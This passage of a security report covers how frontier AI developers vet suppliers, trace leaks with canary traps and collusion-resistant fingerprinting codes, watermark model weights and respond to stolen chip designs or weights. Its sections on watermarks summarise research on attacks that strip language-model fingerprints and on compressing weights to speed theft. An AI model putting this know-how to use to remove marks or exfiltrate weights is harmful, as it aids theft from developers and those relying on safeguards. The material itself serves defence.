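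The NIST guide by Boyens and colleagues, which is voluntary for private companies, includes a template for assessing a supplier that covers scope, threats, the supplier's weaknesses, the impact of a failure and the response. For a company bidding to assemble racks, the developer would first list which drawings the bidder will hold and who might want them. It would then look for weaknesses, perhaps by asking the bidder to show how it separates two customers' files, and estimate the harm if the drawings leaked. The response might be to reject the bidder, pay for improvements or send fewer drawings. The developer has to complete these steps before it sends the detailed bid documents.

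Developers should separately check who owns or influences a supplier. The NIST control that Thiergart and colleagues adopt for supplier reviews covers "foreign ownership, control or influence" and whether the supplier can assess its own subcontractors. A share register may not reveal influence through a large loan or a dominant customer. The developer should also check for ownership or influence by domestic rivals, since a competitor could make better use of a workload specification than most foreign governments could.

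The draft applies the same five sensitivity levels to the supplier's staff as to the developer's own employees. People at the lowest two levels sign an ordinary non-disclosure agreement and accept monitoring. At the third level, they must report foreign contacts and accept limits on second jobs, and at the fifth, they accept restrictions that apply after they leave. Everyone signs again at least once a year. Screening recurs every 18 months at the lowest level and every 13 months at the highest.

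Thiergart and colleagues admit that private vetting is limited and may need government help. A company can't search intelligence files, and it may break employment law if it rejects engineers because of their nationality. The screening control requires the supplier to list every person authorised to work on the product. This simple requirement may be the control's most useful part, because the developer then knows whose access to cancel.

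Later inspections should test specific promises. An inspector could pick one drawing and ask who opened it last month, where the backups are and which subcontractor has a copy. If the supplier takes a week to answer, its written policy offers little assurance. The developer also needs the right to inspect subcontractors, or at least to see the results when the supplier inspects them.

### What happened when the Pentagon tried this on a large scale

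The US defence department created the Cybersecurity Maturity Model Certification (CMMC) to check its suppliers' security. Contractors that held sensitive but unclassified information already had to meet the 110 requirements of the NIST standard SP 800-171, but for years the department mostly took their word that they did. In 2019 its inspector general found that contractors weren't consistently applying the required controls.

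A recent settlement suggests that a supplier's false security declarations can go uncorrected for years. On 3 November 2026 the Justice Department announced that ILC Dover and ILC Astrospace, which make aerospace equipment, would pay $13 million over alleged security failures between January 2018 and October 2024. According to Legal 500's *DOJ Reaches $13 Million False Claims Act Settlement With Defense Contractors* (2026), the government alleged that the companies submitted inaccurate assessments, lacked required security plans and stored engineering documents with a cloud provider without making sure it met the security requirements, but didn't identify any particular breach. No court tested the allegations, but if they are true, the government relied on inaccurate information for nearly seven years.

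The government could pursue the companies under the False Claims Act, which punishes anyone who knowingly bills the government for work that breaks the contract's conditions. An AI developer buying for itself can't use that law and would have to sue for breach of contract. It would need to show what the breach had cost, which is difficult if nothing is known to have leaked.

CMMC was meant to replace trust with evidence. It has three levels:

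- Level 1 covers basic contract information and has 15 requirements, which the contractor checks itself every year.
- Level 2 covers more sensitive material, such as technical drawings, and has the 110 requirements. Some contracts would accept a self-assessment every three years, while others would need an independent assessor.
- Level 3 adds protections against advanced attackers, and government assessors check them.

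The first phase began on 10 November 2025 with self-assessments. Independent assessments were to become generally required a year later, but the Department of War, as the Department of Defense now calls itself, suspended that phase on 13 July 2026. For now, its officials may ask only for self-assessments at the first two levels and must amend tenders and contracts that require more, according to National Law Review's *CMMC Phase 2*. The 110 requirements still apply, and the government still carries out some assessments itself.

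The department said it wanted to buy faster and ease the burden on small companies. It then received more than 1,100 responses to a request for comments. SC Media's *Pentagon weighs CMMC reforms after industry feedback* (2026) reports that over half supported the pause. This isn't surprising, since the responses came from contractors who would have had to pay for the assessments. By late October a task force had outlined short- and medium-term reforms, according to Federal News Network's *RFI offers path forward for DoD with CMMC* (2026).

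The cost is a problem for small firms. At a congressional hearing on 18 November, the head of a company with five employees said he had been quoted just under $200,000, or about $40,000 per employee, to prepare for a Level 2 assessment, pay the assessor and fix any faults. Allison Giddens, co-owner of a precision manufacturer, raised a different problem, according to MeriTalk's *Small Defense Contractors Urge Pentagon to Fix CMMC Data Marking*. Customers tell her to send subcontractors only the information they need, but she said nobody can neatly redact an engineering drawing without removing details that the heat-treatment shop relies on.

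Her objection applies to much of the need-to-know advice for AI developers. It is easier to divide a project among firms than to divide a single drawing, and at some point the smallest piece a supplier can use still contains a secret. Other witnesses at the hearing proposed secure online environments where small suppliers could work with sensitive files without building their own protected systems. Giddens thought these environments could limit what companies keep after bidding, though a machine shop would still need printed drawings on the shop floor.

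Few firms had an independent certificate when the suspension came. Infonaligy's *Only 1,042 of 76,598 Companies Have CMMC Level 2 Certification* put the share at 1.4% about six months before the November deadline. Infonaligy is a vendor with an interest in making the deadline sound alarming, but its figures came from the Cyber AB, the non-profit that accredits the assessors. The other 98.6% didn't necessarily have bad security, because many hadn't been assessed.

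The contractors couldn't all have been assessed in time. *GAO Raises Concerns Over CMMC Assessor Capacity Amid Phased Rollout* (Smith, 2026) reports that about 80,000 contractors needed Level 2, but the Cyber AB had authorised only 92 assessment organisations by December 2025, or one for about every 870 contractors. At one assessment a week each, the first round would take about 17 years. The Government Accountability Office (GAO), which audits federal programmes for Congress, told the department to plan for outside factors such as this shortage, and the department agreed.

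The assessors weren't always properly checked either. The department's inspector general reviewed 11 of them and found that two had been authorised without signing the required background agreements and codes of conduct, according to Shaw (2026) in *DoD Audit Flags Weaknesses In Cybersecurity Certification Vetting, Heightening Compliance Risks*. This doesn't show their assessments were wrong, but a customer relying on a certificate would want to know about the missing agreements.

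Surveys give a more favorable picture of the contractors. MeriTalk's *DIB Organizations Continue CMMC Efforts Despite Phase 2 Pause* reported that most respondents to a survey by the security company Redspin had reached Level 2 or were still working towards it. Redspin sells assessments, so its respondents may be unusually committed. *Contractors' CMMC Confidence Rises as Ability to Prove It Falls Behind* (Kovacs, 2026) reported that two other industry surveys found contractors' confidence rising while their ability to prove compliance lagged. None of these figures compares leaks at certified and uncertified firms, so they can't show whether certification reduces leaks.

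CMMC is better evidence of how hard it is to check suppliers than of the benefits. A frontier developer has an easier task, because it has far fewer suppliers and can choose which to inspect. If 20 of them hold secrets that would do serious harm if leaked, it could pay $200,000 for each to prepare and be assessed, or $4 million in total. That is less than the cost of destroying 144 failed accelerators in the earlier example. A Level 2 result is valid for three years, but the developer should check these suppliers more often than that. The Australian firm that lost F-35 data had gone only a year without updating one program.

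### When a supplier is also an investor or a rival

A contract can forbid a supplier to use a developer's information for anything beyond the work it was shared for, but some suppliers have negotiated the right to use it more widely. Satya Nadella, Microsoft's chief executive, said in a November 2025 interview with the podcaster Dwarkesh Patel that Microsoft had access to OpenAI's work on custom chips and systems, except consumer hardware. He said Microsoft, which makes its own accelerator, Maia, would first build what OpenAI had designed and then extend it.

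The full contract isn't public, so it's unclear exactly which Jalapeño files Microsoft can see or how its rights have changed since. But if Nadella described those rights correctly, OpenAI gave Microsoft access in return for money and computing power, so better security wouldn't prevent it. Anyone who shares chip plans with OpenAI, including Broadcom, should ask which of them Microsoft may also receive.

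Other investments create less direct conflicts. Nvidia agreed in November 2025 to invest up to $10 billion in Anthropic, one of its customers. US Federal Trade Commission staff noted in a January 2025 report that partnerships between AI developers and cloud companies can give the cloud companies sensitive technical and business information that others can't get. An investor has good reason to ask about revenue and future computing needs, but an investor that also supplies chips would learn from the answers how badly its customer needs the next delivery.

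When a supplier is also an investor, a developer can separate the two roles by sending financial information to the supplier's finance staff and technical information to a named engineering team, and by forbidding the two groups to exchange it. Lawyers use similar "clean teams" when rivals discuss a merger and can't yet share prices. If the supplier also builds competing models, as Google does with Gemini, the contract should keep people who work on those models off the engineering team. This separation is imperfect because both groups eventually report to the same chief executive, so audit rights matter more than with an ordinary supplier.

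A rival can buy a supplier, as happened with one of OpenAI's customers. Cursor, which makes a programming tool, gave its users access to OpenAI's models. SpaceX, which also develops the Grok models, then bought Cursor. After the purchase, OpenAI announced on 28 August 2026 that it intended to end that access, and proposed 12 November as the date.

OpenAI can switch off access to a model, but it can't take back chip specifications that a supplier already holds. A new owner could copy those files many times in the 11 weeks between the announcement and the proposed date. The contract should therefore let the developer stop new disclosures on the day a sale becomes public, and require the supplier to isolate existing files before the buyer's staff get access. Companies in secret merger talks often can't give earlier notice, even if the contract requires it.

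### Suppliers that can refuse

These protections work only if the supplier agrees to them. A staffing agency that gets half its revenue from one developer probably will, but Nvidia and TSMC have many customers competing for limited production, so they can refuse unusual demands and offer their standard terms instead.

A developer can buy standard accelerators from Nvidia without disclosing how its models work. It only has to disclose how many it wants, and when and where it wants them. It can choose to share more in return for better software or an early say in the next design. If Nvidia won't accept limits on how its staff use a workload trace, the developer can send a public benchmark instead.

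TSMC has to receive the whole chip layout. The developer may not even have its own contract with the foundry, because a partner such as Broadcom can place the order. In that case, a flow-down term binds TSMC only if the partner asks for it and TSMC agrees. TSMC answers security questionnaires from few of its customers, so a developer may have to settle for the foundry's certificates, a visit and a named person to call about a missing wafer. These take TSMC little effort to provide, so they are easier to obtain than a right to search its computers.

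A developer has the most influence over a supplier before it commits to a large order. After tape-out, both sides know that moving to another foundry could delay the developer by many months. Several developers could also ask for the same terms through an industry body, as they might for chip security features. They should get legal advice first, because rivals who negotiate jointly with a supplier risk breaking antitrust law, and they should limit the request to security and exclude prices.

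A large developer could force a five-person supplier to accept unlimited liability and 110 security requirements, and the supplier might sign without being able to comply. The developer would then have a good legal claim against a company that couldn't pay damages. Lending the supplier a secure computer would protect the developer's drawings better.

### What laws and published policies require

California's frontier-AI law, SB 53, which took effect in January 2026, requires large developers to publish how they protect unreleased model weights against theft or alteration by "internal or external parties". That wording covers a supplier who steals weights, but the law doesn't require any supplier checks or contract terms. The European Union's code of practice for general-purpose AI, which developers can sign to show they comply with the AI Act, does ask for background checks on contractors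 who could access unreleased weights. Neither the law nor the code sets terms for a chip designer or builder that never handles the weights.

Industry guidance has a similar gap. The *Issue Brief* from the Frontier Model Forum, whose members include OpenAI, Anthropic and Google, recommends licences that extend a developer's security controls to companies distributing its models, and clear rules for outsiders who test those models. Both would have been useful to Mistral. But the brief gives no advice on confidentiality terms for hardware suppliers, rights to audit them or what should happen when one changes owners.

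The version of Anthropic's Responsible Scaling Policy that Habryka criticised required the company to document how its models would meet the security standard in a partner's environment, but did not require it to publish the evidence. Microsoft's published supplier programme covers more firms. Suppliers that handle its confidential or personal data must declare each year that they meet its requirements, and some need independent confirmation. The programme resembles CMMC before the suspension, including the weakness that many answers come from the supplier itself.

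Laws on reporting incidents may not cover thefts from suppliers either. Under California's SB 53, a theft of model weights counts as a critical safety incident only if it leads to death or injury. If someone stole a workload specification from a chip designer, the developer probably wouldn't have to report it to California, and the designer might not have to tell the developer unless their contract included a notice clause.

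## Tracing a leak and limiting the damage

A notice clause helps only if the supplier discovers a theft and reports it. To trace leaks that nobody reports, a developer can mark the files it sends so that a leaked copy identifies its recipient.

### Giving each recipient a different copy

A marked copy, also called a canary trap, differs slightly from the copies other recipients get. Brass-Gershovich and colleagues place canary traps at level 4 of their scale, but much simpler organisations use them too. Elections Alberta, the Canadian province's election agency, adds fake names to every copy of its voter list. In April 2026 a separatist group called the Centurion Project put a searchable database of nearly three million voters online. Acting on a tip, investigators found fake names in the database and matched them to the copy that the Republican Party of Alberta had received legally in 2025,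 according to Global News. The agency began looking into the leak on 27 April and won a court order against the group three days later.

The fake names identified the copy but not the person who leaked it. The agency's lawyer told the judge he didn't know whether someone from the party had handed over the list or somebody had picked it up from a desk. The court therefore ordered both organisations to name everyone they had given the list to. Elections Alberta's *Message to Albertans from the Chief Electoral Officer* (2026) adds that staff will now check petitions for the same fake names, which may also expose later uses of the list.

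In an ordinary document, the developer can vary the wording, for example by writing "about" in some copies and "roughly" in others. Each choice between two wordings doubles the number of possible versions, so *k* choices can distinguish 2ᵏ recipients. Five choices give 32 versions, enough to send a different one to each of 30 suppliers.

Five variations are just enough to give each of the 30 suppliers a different version. If someone retyped the document carelessly and changed the variations at random, the result would match one of the suppliers' versions 94% of the time, because 30 of the 32 possible versions are in use. With 20 variations there are more than a million possible versions, so a random result would match a supplier's version only about once in 35,000 cases.

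The trap also depends on recipients not sharing their copies with each other. In 2008 Tesla reportedly sent each employee a slightly different email to catch a leaker, but the company's top lawyer forwarded his version to the staff, which gave everyone a safe copy to leak. A supplier's project manager could easily do the same by accident. It's better to add the mark when each engineer opens the file than to send one marked copy to the whole firm.

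### When recipients compare copies

Suppose the developer gives one supplier the version 01101 and another 01011. If the two suppliers compare copies, they will see that the third and fourth marks differ, and they can choose either option for each. They could then produce 01001 or 01111, which belong to two other suppliers, and so frame an innocent firm.

But they can't see the marks on which their copies agree. Collusion-resistant codes rely on this. In the code that Dan Boneh and James Shaw developed in the 1990s, the developer repeats each mark many times and shuffles the positions, so that recipients can't tell which marks belong together. *Robust Fingerprint of Location Trajectories Under Differential Privacy* (2022) gives a small example, shown here before shuffling:

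| Recipient | Code |
|---|---|
| 1 | 111-111-111 |
| 2 | 000-111-111 |
| 3 | 000-000-111 |
| 4 | 000-000-000 |

Only recipient 2 has different symbols in the first and second blocks, so no one else can deliberately treat those blocks differently. If a leaked copy has many more 1s in the second block than in the first, recipient 2 probably took part in the leak.

The rule in the example is to find the first block in which most marks are 1s and accuse the recipient with the same number. For a leaked copy reading 001-011-111, that is recipient 2. But recipients 1 and 3 could have made the same copy together, because their versions differ in all of the first six places. If they placed three 1s at random among those six places, recipient 2 would be wrongly accused half the time, so blocks of three are much too short to support a real accusation.

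Gábor Tardos published a more compact code in 2003. For each mark, the developer picks a random probability and gives each recipient a 1 with that probability. After a leak, the developer scores every recipient by comparing their marks with those in the leaked copy, and sharing a rare symbol counts most. Suppose the probability of a 1 was 10% and the leaked copy has a 1. In the version analysed in *Optimal symmetric Tardos traitor tracing schemes* (Laarhoven and de Weger, 2011), a recipient who also has a 1 gains three points, and one who has a 0 loses a third of a point. Innocent recipients' scores average zero, so over many marks the guilty recipients' scores stand out.

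The number of marks needed is:

marks = A × c² × ln(n/ε)

Here *n* is the number of recipients, *c* is the largest group of colluders the code must withstand, and ε is the acceptable chance of accusing any innocent recipient. Tardos's original proof used A = 100, and Laarhoven and de Weger proved that 23.79 is enough. For 30 suppliers, two colluders and a 0.1% chance of a false accusation, ln(30,000) is about 10.31, so the code needs about 4,124 marks by Tardos's formula or 981 by the later one. By the later formula, allowing for a third colluder raises the number of marks to about 2,207, while having 300 suppliers instead of 30, still with two colluders, raises it only to about 1,200.

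A one-page memo doesn't have room for 981 harmless changes, and even a film barely does. *Tardos fingerprinting is better than we thought* cites a typical capacity of about seven bits per minute of video, so 981 marks would take 140 minutes. A chip layout has billions of shapes and a weights file has billions of numbers, so both have plenty of room. A long specification might too, but somebody would have to check that hundreds of changes hadn't altered its meaning.

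The mathematics fails if recipients can destroy marks without finding them. They can do this by rewriting a memo in their own words, and they can damage the marks in chip designs and model weights in similar ways.

### Marks in chip designs

A designer can mark hardware code with distinctive names and comments, but these usually disappear when a synthesizer turns the code into gates. Marks in the circuit itself last longer. Many gates compute the same result if the designer swaps their two inputs, so each of these gates can carry one bit that remains visible in the layout. The swap can slightly change a signal's timing, so engineers have to recheck every version. A thief who suspects this method can try to erase the marks by swapping inputs at random or running the whole circuit through a synthesizer.

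Marks of this kind are useful in files for bidders and design contractors. They are less useful after manufacture because a foundry makes every chip from the same layout, so only a serial number can show whether the tester or the assembler lost a stolen chip. The developer should leave the foundry's copy unmarked, since a mistake in that file could ruin every chip.

### Marks in model weights

A watermark that is identical in every copy can help prove that a leaked model belongs to the developer, but it can't show which recipient leaked the model. To identify the leaker, the developer has to put a different watermark in each copy.

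*Scalable Fingerprinting of Large Language Models* (Nasery, Hayase and colleagues, 2025) trained an eight-billion-parameter model to give particular answers to secret questions. The answers were sensible but uncommon, so an unrelated model would seldom give them. The model could learn 24,576 of these question-answer pairs without a significant loss of performance. When it learned 8,192 pairs and was then trained further on ordinary instructions, it still gave the chosen answers to over 60% of the secret questions.

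The owner can ask the questions through somebody else's chatbot, without obtaining the weights. Suppose the owner secretly chooses the answer to each of 100 questions from three candidates, then claims the model only if more than 60 of the chatbot's answers match. By the researchers' formula, the chance of wrongly claiming an unrelated model is below one in a million. However, a suspect can block a question after seeing it once, so the owner needs many questions.

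To identify leakers, Nasery and colleagues put a random selection of the pairs in each copy. They tested this with 2,048 copies and groups of three recipients who combined their copies to avoid detection. With more than 2,048 pairs in total, or about 500 per copy, the method almost always identified at least one of the three, though it isn't guaranteed to identify all three.

*Plug-and-Play Multi-Licensee Robust Watermarking for Mixture-of-Experts LLMs* (Liu, Shin and Wang, 2026) puts the mark in the model's choice of experts. The owner trains a set of small changes to the attention layers once, then combines them differently for each recipient. When a prompt starts with a secret phrase, the changes steer the router towards particular experts, and that choice represents one symbol of the recipient's code. For a code of eight symbols with six possible values each, 48 trained changes are enough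 for about 1.7 million different copies.

Across five models, Liu and colleagues report up to 100% accuracy with access to the weights and at least 98.8% from the model's output probabilities alone. At 98.8%, up to 1.2% of identifications could be wrong or fail, well above the 0.1% limit on false accusations in the earlier calculation. They recommend relying mainly on the weights, which an owner might get through a court order, and treating the outputs as supporting evidence.

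Recipients can also average the parameters of their copies. *BlackCATT* (2026) found that ordinary per-copy marks weren't enough to trace averaged models. Marks designed for averaging were likely to expose groups of up to three or four colluders, depending on the dataset, even after the colluders removed some of the parameters and retrained the rest. These experiments used standard image-classification datasets, so they are only a rough guide to frontier language models. *Efficient, Robust, and Anti-Collusion Fingerprinting of Image Diffusion Models* (2026) instead designs the copies so that a merged model doesn't work at all.

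Ordinary editing and compression do limited damage to marks embedded in a model. *LineageMark* (2026) put four users' marks in a language model with 1.3 billion parameters. All four survived five kinds of light fine-tuning, compression to 8 bits per number, and random removal of 40% of the parameters. After compression to 4 bits, more than 90% of each mark was still readable.

A thief may compress the weights much further. In *Aggressive Compression Enables LLM Weight Theft*, Brown, Rivera and colleagues (2026) compressed a model with 1.5 billion parameters about 16-fold, to roughly one bit per parameter, then repaired it by training it on a billion tokens. Its accuracy on a standard knowledge test fell by only 1.6%. They still judge forensic watermarks the most promising of the three defences they studied, because watermarks are cheap and reasonably robust.

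Deliberate attacks are a bigger problem. *Are Robust LLM Fingerprints Adversarially Robust?* (Nasery, Contente and colleagues, 2025) describes attacks that completely bypassed ten recent fingerprinting methods while keeping the models useful. A suspect model that shows no fingerprint could therefore still be a stolen copy.

### False accusations and altered data

Even a perfect match doesn't prove that a supplier leaked on purpose. Hackers may have broken into its network, or a subcontractor may have lost the file. Someone at the developer may have leaked the supplier's version, since the developer made it. Before accusing anyone, the developer should check who on its own staff could open that version, compare the match with the access logs and ask the supplier to preserve its records. In the meantime, the developer can stop sending the supplier new files.

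Škorić and colleagues argue that false accusations must be extremely rare, because otherwise every accusation becomes doubtful. Missing a leaker is less serious if the owner can gather evidence from several leaks. A film studio may get many chances to do this, but a chip developer might see only one stolen file.

Marks can also introduce errors into engineering data. If one copy of a cooling specification gives a limit of 45 degrees and another gives 46, the difference may not harm the pumps, but two suppliers who compare notes for a legitimate reason could waste a week finding out which figure is right. A false pressure limit could injure someone. The developer should vary wording, spacing or paragraph order, but never dimensions, tolerances or safety limits. It should use fake entries only where nobody will act on them. For example, a contact list could include an invented person with a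 mailbox that should never receive anything.

### Noticing a leak sooner

When a supplier's engineer reads a document on the developer's server, the developer can turn off downloading and display the reader's name and the time faintly across the page. Somebody can still photograph the screen, as in the TSMC case, but will have to crop the photo or retype the text to hide the source.

Access logs show who opened a file, when and from where. They are most useful if unusual behaviour triggers an alert, for example when an account that normally opens three drawings a day opens 40. An alert about documents opened from outside the office might have caught the TSMC engineers.

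Decoys can expose intruders who look through shared folders or servers. The developer can put a file of fake passwords in each supplier's shared folder, with a different login in each file. The logins don't open anything, but trying to use one raises an alarm and shows which folder the intruder has read. A fake model name on a server works similarly, and might have caught the people who reportedly reached Mythos by guessing. False alarms should be rare, although a curious employee or an automatic security scan could cause one. Decoys won't detect a thief who takes only the design files.

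The developer can also search ransomware gangs' sites for its project names. If it hires a monitoring company to do this, that company becomes another supplier with a list of code names. It's safer to plant a unique, meaningless phrase in each supplier's files and give the monitoring company only those phrases to search for.

Detection is most valuable while a theft is still under way. Brown and colleagues model a thief's chance of finishing undetected as (1 − *p*)ᵀ, where *p* is the chance of detection each day and T is the number of days the theft takes. If *p* is 5%, a thief who needs 23 days, as in the earlier example of a cap on outgoing data, has about a 31% chance of success. Compressing the weights 16-fold shortens the theft to about a day and a half and raises that chance to 93%. To bring it back to 31%, the developer would need a 56% chance of detecting the thief each day.

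### What a developer can still change

The table gives rough times for the response to each kind of leak.

| What leaked | What the developer can change | Time needed | What the thief keeps |
|---|---|---|---|
| Logins and keys | Cancel them and issue new ones | Minutes to days | Anything already copied |
| Internal names | Choose new ones without an obvious pattern | Days to weeks | The old names, which may help in reading other stolen files |
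| Network and camera layouts | Addresses, access rules, camera positions, guard routines | Weeks to months | The positions of walls and cable ducts |
| Chip design | The next chip, and sometimes the current firmware | Years | The whole design |
| Model weights | Nothing in the stolen copy | No recall possible | A working model |
| Algorithmic insight | Nothing | No recall possible | The technique |

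When logins are stolen, the supplier has to shut the intruder out before receiving new passwords, or the intruder will steal those too. Some keys, such as those built permanently into a chip, can't be replaced.

Suppose a thief steals a 90-day login on its first day. If the supplier takes ten days to notice and another 16 to tell the developer, about as long as Mixpanel took to send OpenAI its affected data, the thief has 26 days of access. A contract requiring the supplier to tell the developer within 72 hours of noticing would cut this to 13 days. A login that expires after eight hours would limit access to eight hours, however slow the supplier was. The exception is if the thief still controlled the supplier's computer and could take a new login each day.

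Short-lived access does little to protect small files, because a thief can copy a specification in seconds. It works much better for a large archive or a model that the thief can only use remotely. Once files have been stolen, the developer should check its record of releases to see what the supplier held, and make the supplier destroy any old copies it should already have destroyed.

Changing leaked internal names stops a caller from using them to pass as a colleague, provided the help desk knows that the old names have leaked. Names that customers already use in their software are harder to change. If a network diagram is stolen, the developer should start with the management network, where new addresses and tighter access rules can make the diagram misleading within weeks.

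A chip design stays exposed for much longer, because a replacement takes many months to produce and few developers would scrap thousands of working accelerators when it arrived. The developer can turn off debugging functions described in the stolen files and fix any firmware flaws the files reveal. The stolen layout is also hard to use, because it is drawn for one foundry's manufacturing process and another foundry can't make the chip from it without changes.

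After model weights leak, takedown requests and court orders can remove some public copies and discourage established companies from using them. They can't reach every private copy, so the developer should assume that somebody will remove the model's safeguards, and should warn the people this puts at risk. For example, if the model is good at finding software flaws, software makers need to know quickly so they can look for those flaws before attackers do.

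A leaked insight may leave no copy to trace. The only clue might be a rival's sudden improvement, which could also result from independent discovery. If the developer learns that its competitors already have the insight, it can at least stop protecting it and let its own researchers and chip partners discuss the technique freely.
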